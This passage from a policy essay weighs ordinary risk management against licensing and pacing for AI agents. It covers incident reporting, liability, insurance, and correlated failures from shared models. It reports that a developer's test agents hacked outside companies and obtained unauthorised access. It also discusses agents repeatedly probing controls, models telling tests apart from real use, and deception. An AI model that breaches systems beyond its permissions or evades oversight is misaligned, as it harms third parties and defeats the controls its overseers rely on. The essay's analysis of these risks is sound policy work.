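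New York's and Illinois's laws would have had the same gap even if they had been in force. The EU Code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits the attack much better because it doesn't depend on an injury. The Code is less clear about how it treats a model that its developer hasn't yet put on the market. The tested agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI used only internally.

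In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed. Constantin reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack but probably not the false tip in Philadelphia, because a public form has no security controls to get past and the tip exposed no confidential information. A definition based on unauthorised actions against outsiders would cover both, but it would need a minimum level of seriousness to keep the number of reports manageable.

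The state has meanwhile used more general laws. Its lawsuit of 16 November alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The state is seeking an injunction and civil penalties. Such a lawsuit can be brought over an incident with fewer than 50 casualties, but it comes months after the event. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

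Two days later the state published recommendations for new legislation, summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). They would expand incident reporting, require developers to have verified procedures for shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Verification matters because an untested procedure may fail when needed. The shutdown power would also need careful limits, because customers could suddenly lose a model they depend on, as Anthropic's did in June. *Trust but Verify* raises the practical problem of how officials should sort the reports they receive. A broader definition of incidents will help only if the state has enough staff to read the reports.

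### Waymo's recalls and freeway suspension

Road safety regulators already act on near misses. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. A rule modelled on SB 53's first three categories would not have required the company to report these incidents to the state.

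The suspension was also partial. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that a week later the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where their injury record is good. The state's decision to restrict only freeways seems proportionate, because the fault appeared there. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, which makes sense because all its cars run similar software. It was the company's second such pause of the year, which may mean it resumed too early after the first, although the two pauses could have had different causes.

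By 30 November Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). For a driverless car, a recall can be a software update that the company installs remotely. US carmakers must notify the federal regulator within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists, even if it has injured no one and they can't repair it yet. Until a repair exists, the only way to protect people is to restrict how the cars operate. A payment agent's vendor should likewise report a fault before it has a solution, because the city can assign a clerk to the affected invoices the same day.

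This system also depends on honest reports. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, the company sent federal investigators a report that left out the dragging. Cruise later admitted that the report was false and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. Video recorded by the car revealed the omission. A regulator of AI agents would need an equivalent record that the developer couldn't edit.

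### Whether reporting reduces harm

Aviation provides the best-known case for incident reporting. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. The US government then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential reports since 1976. NASA runs it so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator that licenses them. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

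Flying has become much safer since then. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint group of industry and government, calculates that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. But airlines also installed better terrain warnings and improved their training in those years, and no comparable country made the other improvements without collecting reports. The decline therefore doesn't show how many lives the reporting system saved, though the near miss before the TWA crash shows how a shared report could have saved some.

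A review of 43 studies found some evidence that hospitals changed their procedures after incident reports, but little evidence that patients did better as a result (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015, *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?*). One reason may be that staff report few of the incidents that occur. Another study compared three ways of finding harm in the records of 795 patients. Together the methods found 393 adverse events, of which the hospitals' voluntary reports had captured four (Classen and colleagues, 2011, *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured*).

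A regulator therefore can't treat a fall in the number of AI incident reports as proof of greater safety, since companies may simply be reporting less. Penalties can further discourage reporting. OpenAI disclosed the break-in without a clear duty to do so, and California sued it less than four months later. The state had good reason to sue over an attack on another company, and OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret when its victim already knew. But a developer whose agents cause an incident that no outsider has noticed may decide not to report it. Aviation regulators address this problem by treating honest reports of mistakes leniently and punishing concealment, though a company that carelessly exposes others to harm should still be penalized.

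The city can use the same approach with its clerks, who won't report approving a forged request if they expect to lose their jobs for it. It can also measure how much its own reporting misses by tracking who finds each wrongful payment first. If clerks find 18 of the year's 20 before anyone outside complains, their checks are working reasonably well. If suppliers find most of them, the city is probably overlooking others that suppliers have no reason to mention, such as overpayments.

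## Whether ordinary risk management is enough for AI agents

The city can manage its payment agent because it can count wrong payments, afford the first few, and narrow the agent's permissions before there are many more. Researchers and developers disagree about whether this approach works for AI agents in general. Much of the disagreement is about whether the first failure would be limited enough to recover and learn from.

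### The case for ordinary treatment

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for ordinary risk management in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI as a tool, without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. They still consider AI important, and put it in the same category as electricity and the internet.

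Narayanan and Kapoor argue in part that society has more time to adapt than the pace of new models suggests. After a model appears, developers have to build products on it, and customers have to change how they work. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor list about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, and most of them rely on decades-old statistical methods.

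They also expect the organisations that use AI to provide much of the control over it. They think that if a person has to approve every action, the approvals will become automatic or a less careful competitor will win. They prefer monitoring, logins with minimal access, automatic cut-offs and reversible actions, most of which the city already uses. An agent also has to prove reliable before it gets more access. If a robot broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster, its owners would switch it off long before anyone trusted it with a more important job.

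*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) favours resilience against misuse, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. It argues that keeping powerful models from spreading gains a few months at most, so governments should urgently help hospitals, schools and power grids defend themselves. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years, and they became core tools for defenders.

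Another argument for ordinary risk management is that it is already in place. If an AI agent pays a thief, the finance director, the vendor, the auditor and the courts all have defined roles in responding. A new licensing system would first need a statute, a budget and staff who understand the tests.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can skip the slow process of adoption and that the US government has invested too little in resilience. They also accept that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic loss of data, and that the company's later bankruptcy would do little to make up for the loss. Their analysis excludes military AI.

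### Where ordinary methods can fail

The city's calculations depend on failure rates from tests, and those rates may not hold in use. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had made.

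The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that tests before release do not reliably predict how AI systems behave in use, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real work. Even supporters of ordinary risk management see a measurement problem. Gilbane Advisor (2026) quotes Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan as writing that the industry lacks "good tools for measuring reliability" in agents.

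Evidence also goes out of date. The city needs 27 working days without an error to show that an agent meets its limit. If it received a new model every two months, it would spend almost two thirds of its time gathering evidence about the current version. Some organisations also adopt AI quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, points out that within four years models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. This doesn't refute the general argument, because software is easier to test and undo than a medical decision, but the companies that adopted agents this quickly also run the most capable ones.

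The July break-in by OpenAI's agents is harder to reconcile with the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's risks to come mainly from deployment, where customers and regulators can set limits. The break-in happened during a developer's own test, and the agents obtained access that nobody had given them. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents also hacked a second company, Modal Labs. The sponsors of three state AI laws called recent incidents like it a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

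An agent that looks for ways around its controls can also try repeatedly, which raises its chance of getting past them. If two safeguards each miss one bad action in ten, independently of each other, an accidental error gets past both one time in 100. An agent that makes 100 separate attempts has a 63 percent chance of getting past both at least once if nobody reacts to the failed attempts.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem that defenders can address by examining a model's internals, using other AI systems to detect deception, and adding protections outside the model. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a critique from the AI Futures Project, argues that control is not enough if the model's own goals are wrong. It also objects to classifying catastrophe as a "speculative" risk and then giving it low priority.

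For the payment agent, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better argument. If the bank enforces a daily cap of $400,000, the agent can't exceed it no matter how it behaves. Developers' research agents are different because the barrier around them failed in July.

### Two hundred cities on one model

Suppose 200 cities use payment agents built on the same model. Each city has a 5 percent chance per year of a fault that costs it $100,000, roughly what the original city would lose to a bad update if its clerks checked only a tenth of payments. The faults could have separate causes, such as one city's odd invoice format, or one bad update could break every agent at once.

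| | Separate faults | One shared update |
|---|---|---|
| A city's chance of a fault in a year | 5% | 5% |
| Expected loss per year, all cities | $1 million | $1 million |
| Typical year | About 10 cities lose $100,000 each | Nobody loses anything |
| Worst year in a hundred | About 18 cities, $1.8 million | All 200 cities, $20 million |

If each of the 200 cities paid $10,000 a year into a common fund, the annual $2 million would cover separate faults in almost every year, but only a tenth of the loss from a bad update. The fund would reach the full $20 million at the start of its tenth year, and there is a 37 percent chance that the bad update would come before then. After the update, all 200 cities would also need the vendor's engineers in the same week.

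A shared cause also makes it slower to establish how rare faults are. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a city has a fault less than once every 20 years on average takes 60 city-years without a fault. If faults occur separately in each city, 200 cities accumulate that record in under four months. But if faults come from updates that every city receives, 200 cities provide no more evidence than one, so gathering it takes 60 years.

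In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. AI agents could be similarly exposed to failures at a shared supplier. Staufer and colleagues warn that reliance on the same three model families creates potential single points of failure, through outages, price changes or a less safe new version. Only nine of the 30 agents in their index explicitly let customers choose between model providers. Barrett and colleagues list correlated failures across high-stakes uses among the ways a general-purpose model could cause catastrophic harm.

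Using several models would help, but probably less than it seems. Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that, on one public leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. A city that uses a second model to check the first should therefore not multiply their error rates as if the errors were independent.

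Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restricting powerful models to a few companies because many systems would then share the same weaknesses. They compare this danger to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Windows. This is a drawback of licensing, although the market has become concentrated without licensing.

Ordinary methods can still reduce a shared loss if the cities cooperate. Suppose an update causes two wrong payments a day in every city, and clerks check a tenth of payments. A single city has about a one in five chance of finding an error on the first day. Across all 200 cities, clerks would find about 40 errors that day, compared with the usual one or two. If the vendor collected the counts every evening and every city stopped its agent by the end of the second day, the total loss would be $4 million instead of $20 million.

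Installing the update in ten cities first would help more. In three days their clerks would find about six errors, when they would normally find none. The loss would be about $300,000, and the other 190 cities could refuse the update. This works only if the model's developer lets vendors delay a change. It also would not reveal a weakness that is already in every copy and stays harmless until a thief discovers it.

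No single city has much reason to organise this, since most of the benefit goes to other cities. The vendor is better placed to do it, or a regulator could require it.

### What insurers will cover

Organisations normally insure against losses too large to bear alone, but insurance works best when customers don't all claim at once. Suppose an insurer of the 200 cities keeps enough capital for the worst year in a hundred, and investors want a 10 percent annual return on that capital. Before other expenses, the insurer would have to charge each city about $5,400 a year for separate faults and $14,500 for the shared update, even though the expected loss per city is $5,000 in both cases.

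Some insurers are excluding AI from liability coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US market, has offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for some of its liability policies that would apply to any use of AI.

Other companies sell insurance designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that can pay when a model performs much worse than it did in initial tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance for agents with its own standard and testing. These products give vendors a financial reason to measure failures, but they are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce failures.

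Insurers mainly lack data. A car insurer has millions of past claims, and this year's drivers resemble last year's. An insurer of agents may not know how many are running, what each one is allowed to do or which customers share a model version, and an update can make the claims history irrelevant. The states' confidential incident reports won't help much. The 200 cities could supply better figures by pooling their counts of invoices, wrong payments and updates.

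The city should also check its existing crime insurance policy. Many of these policies pay much less when a thief obtains money by deception than when he steals it directly, and the wording may require that the thief deceived an employee. It is better to ask the insurer, before making a claim, whether an AI agent counts as an employee.

Nuclear power has had a similar insurance problem since the 1950s. American home insurance still excludes nuclear accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each reactor operator buys private cover, now $500 million per site, and all operators contribute if an accident costs more, up to a total of about $16 billion. An equivalent pool for frontier AI would have only a few members, and one very large loss could exhaust it. The cap on liability also shifts the risk of larger losses to the public, which weakens the incentive that insurance is supposed to create.

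### Proposals to slow development

If a failure is too large to insure and too rare to learn from, the remaining option is to take more care beforehand. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown now.

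The signatories argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down but fears being the only one to do it. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training, so a company can stop by itself after a serious incident. A longer slowdown would need a way to check that competitors were complying, which is why the letter first asked for tools to do this.

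By then Anthropic had concluded that publishing safety practices was no longer enough, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a policy framework with the same title as Amodei's essay, put it in June. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the developer
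- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors
- measures to pace the frontier as a whole

He opposes a pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. That is roughly 43 to 64 working days, or two to three times what the EU's Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. The wait would give evaluators time to repeat a failed test, and it would cover a developer's internal use of the model, which conditions on public release don't. But a fixed wait improves safety only if somebody can extend it when the results are bad. Amodei would also let the government block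 training or release.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Karpf (2026) had raised a related objection in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioning whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

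The charge is stronger against some parts of the plan than others. Fixed costs such as audits burden small developers more, especially if a low compute threshold brings them under the law. A waiting period before using a new model for research sets back the leading developer most, because it has the best model. But slowing everyone down could also help the leader stay ahead. Legislators could reduce the danger by setting the thresholds themselves and exempting developers whose models score far below the frontier in tests.

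Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal government. The June directive that took Anthropic's models off the market appears to meet all three criteria. A waiting period enacted by Congress would clearly meet only the first, at least if the danger is that a developer loses control of its own model.

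*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. The EU's new strict liability rules, which cover software, apply from 9 December 2026. Under strict liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. The EU rules compensate individuals for injury and for damage to property or data, so a European city that lost money because of a faulty payment agent would still have to rely on its contract.

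Liability encourages care as long as the company can pay. If a developer with $50 billion in assets causes $200 billion in damage, it can pay at most a quarter of that, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the accident. Liability also can't help the people killed in an accident.

### When nobody can afford trial and error

Ordinary risk management is enough for harms like double payments, which are frequent enough to count, small enough to absorb and visible to the people who can correct them. It can also work for a diverted payment, which is too rare for one city to count, if a hard limit keeps the loss affordable. Critics of this approach have the better case when the failure starts inside a developer, or when the first failure could kill many people. Shared failures, such as a bad update, fall in between. Cities can manage them by pooling their counts and installing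 updates in stages, but separate contracts won't provide for either.

Governments license and inspect aviation and nuclear power as they do other ordinary industries, but these two don't wait for accidents to reveal the failure rate. A fault that could destroy an airliner must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it. That is about 114,000 years of flying, which manufacturers can't prove by test flights, so they have to analyse how each part can fail, provide backups and control every change to the design.

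Even aviation's safety system depends on grounding unsafe aircraft in time. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed after its flight-control software acted on a faulty reading from one sensor. Other aircraft with the same software kept flying until a second crash in March 2019 brought the death toll to 346. Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX worldwide. They could do this quickly because they knew which airlines flew it and passengers could use other planes. Nobody keeps an equivalent public register of which organisations use which AI model. An organisation can also stop its agent safely only if it has kept another way to do the work.

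Nuclear engineers can estimate the risk of accidents they have rarely or never seen. US regulators use a benchmark of one severe core accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Demonstrating that directly would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, but the world's reactors have accumulated only about 20,000. Engineers instead measure how often pumps, valves and generators fail, then calculate which combinations of failures would damage the core. Kaplan and Garrick developed their definition of risk in this field.

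The calculation can be badly wrong if the parts fail together. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators, and three reactors melted down.

Part of this method carries over to AI agents. The city can measure how often approvers miss a forgery and test whether the bank enforces the payment cap. But the city can't break the model into parts with known failure rates, and an agent trying to evade its controls could defeat several of them in the same way. A safety case for a very capable agent should therefore depend as much as possible on barriers that an outsider can test separately, and it should hold even if the model looks for gaps between them.

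Narayanan and Kapoor also think nuclear power is the right comparison for AI accidents, but they draw a different lesson. They see little reason for countries to race to adopt AI carelessly, because accidents harm the country where they happen. They add that the backlash against nuclear power held back its benefits. That concern is fair, since applying the same level of caution to every invoice agent would waste money and leave clerks doing dull work. Their argument about where the harm falls is weaker for agents connected to the internet, since the July attack harmed other companies first.
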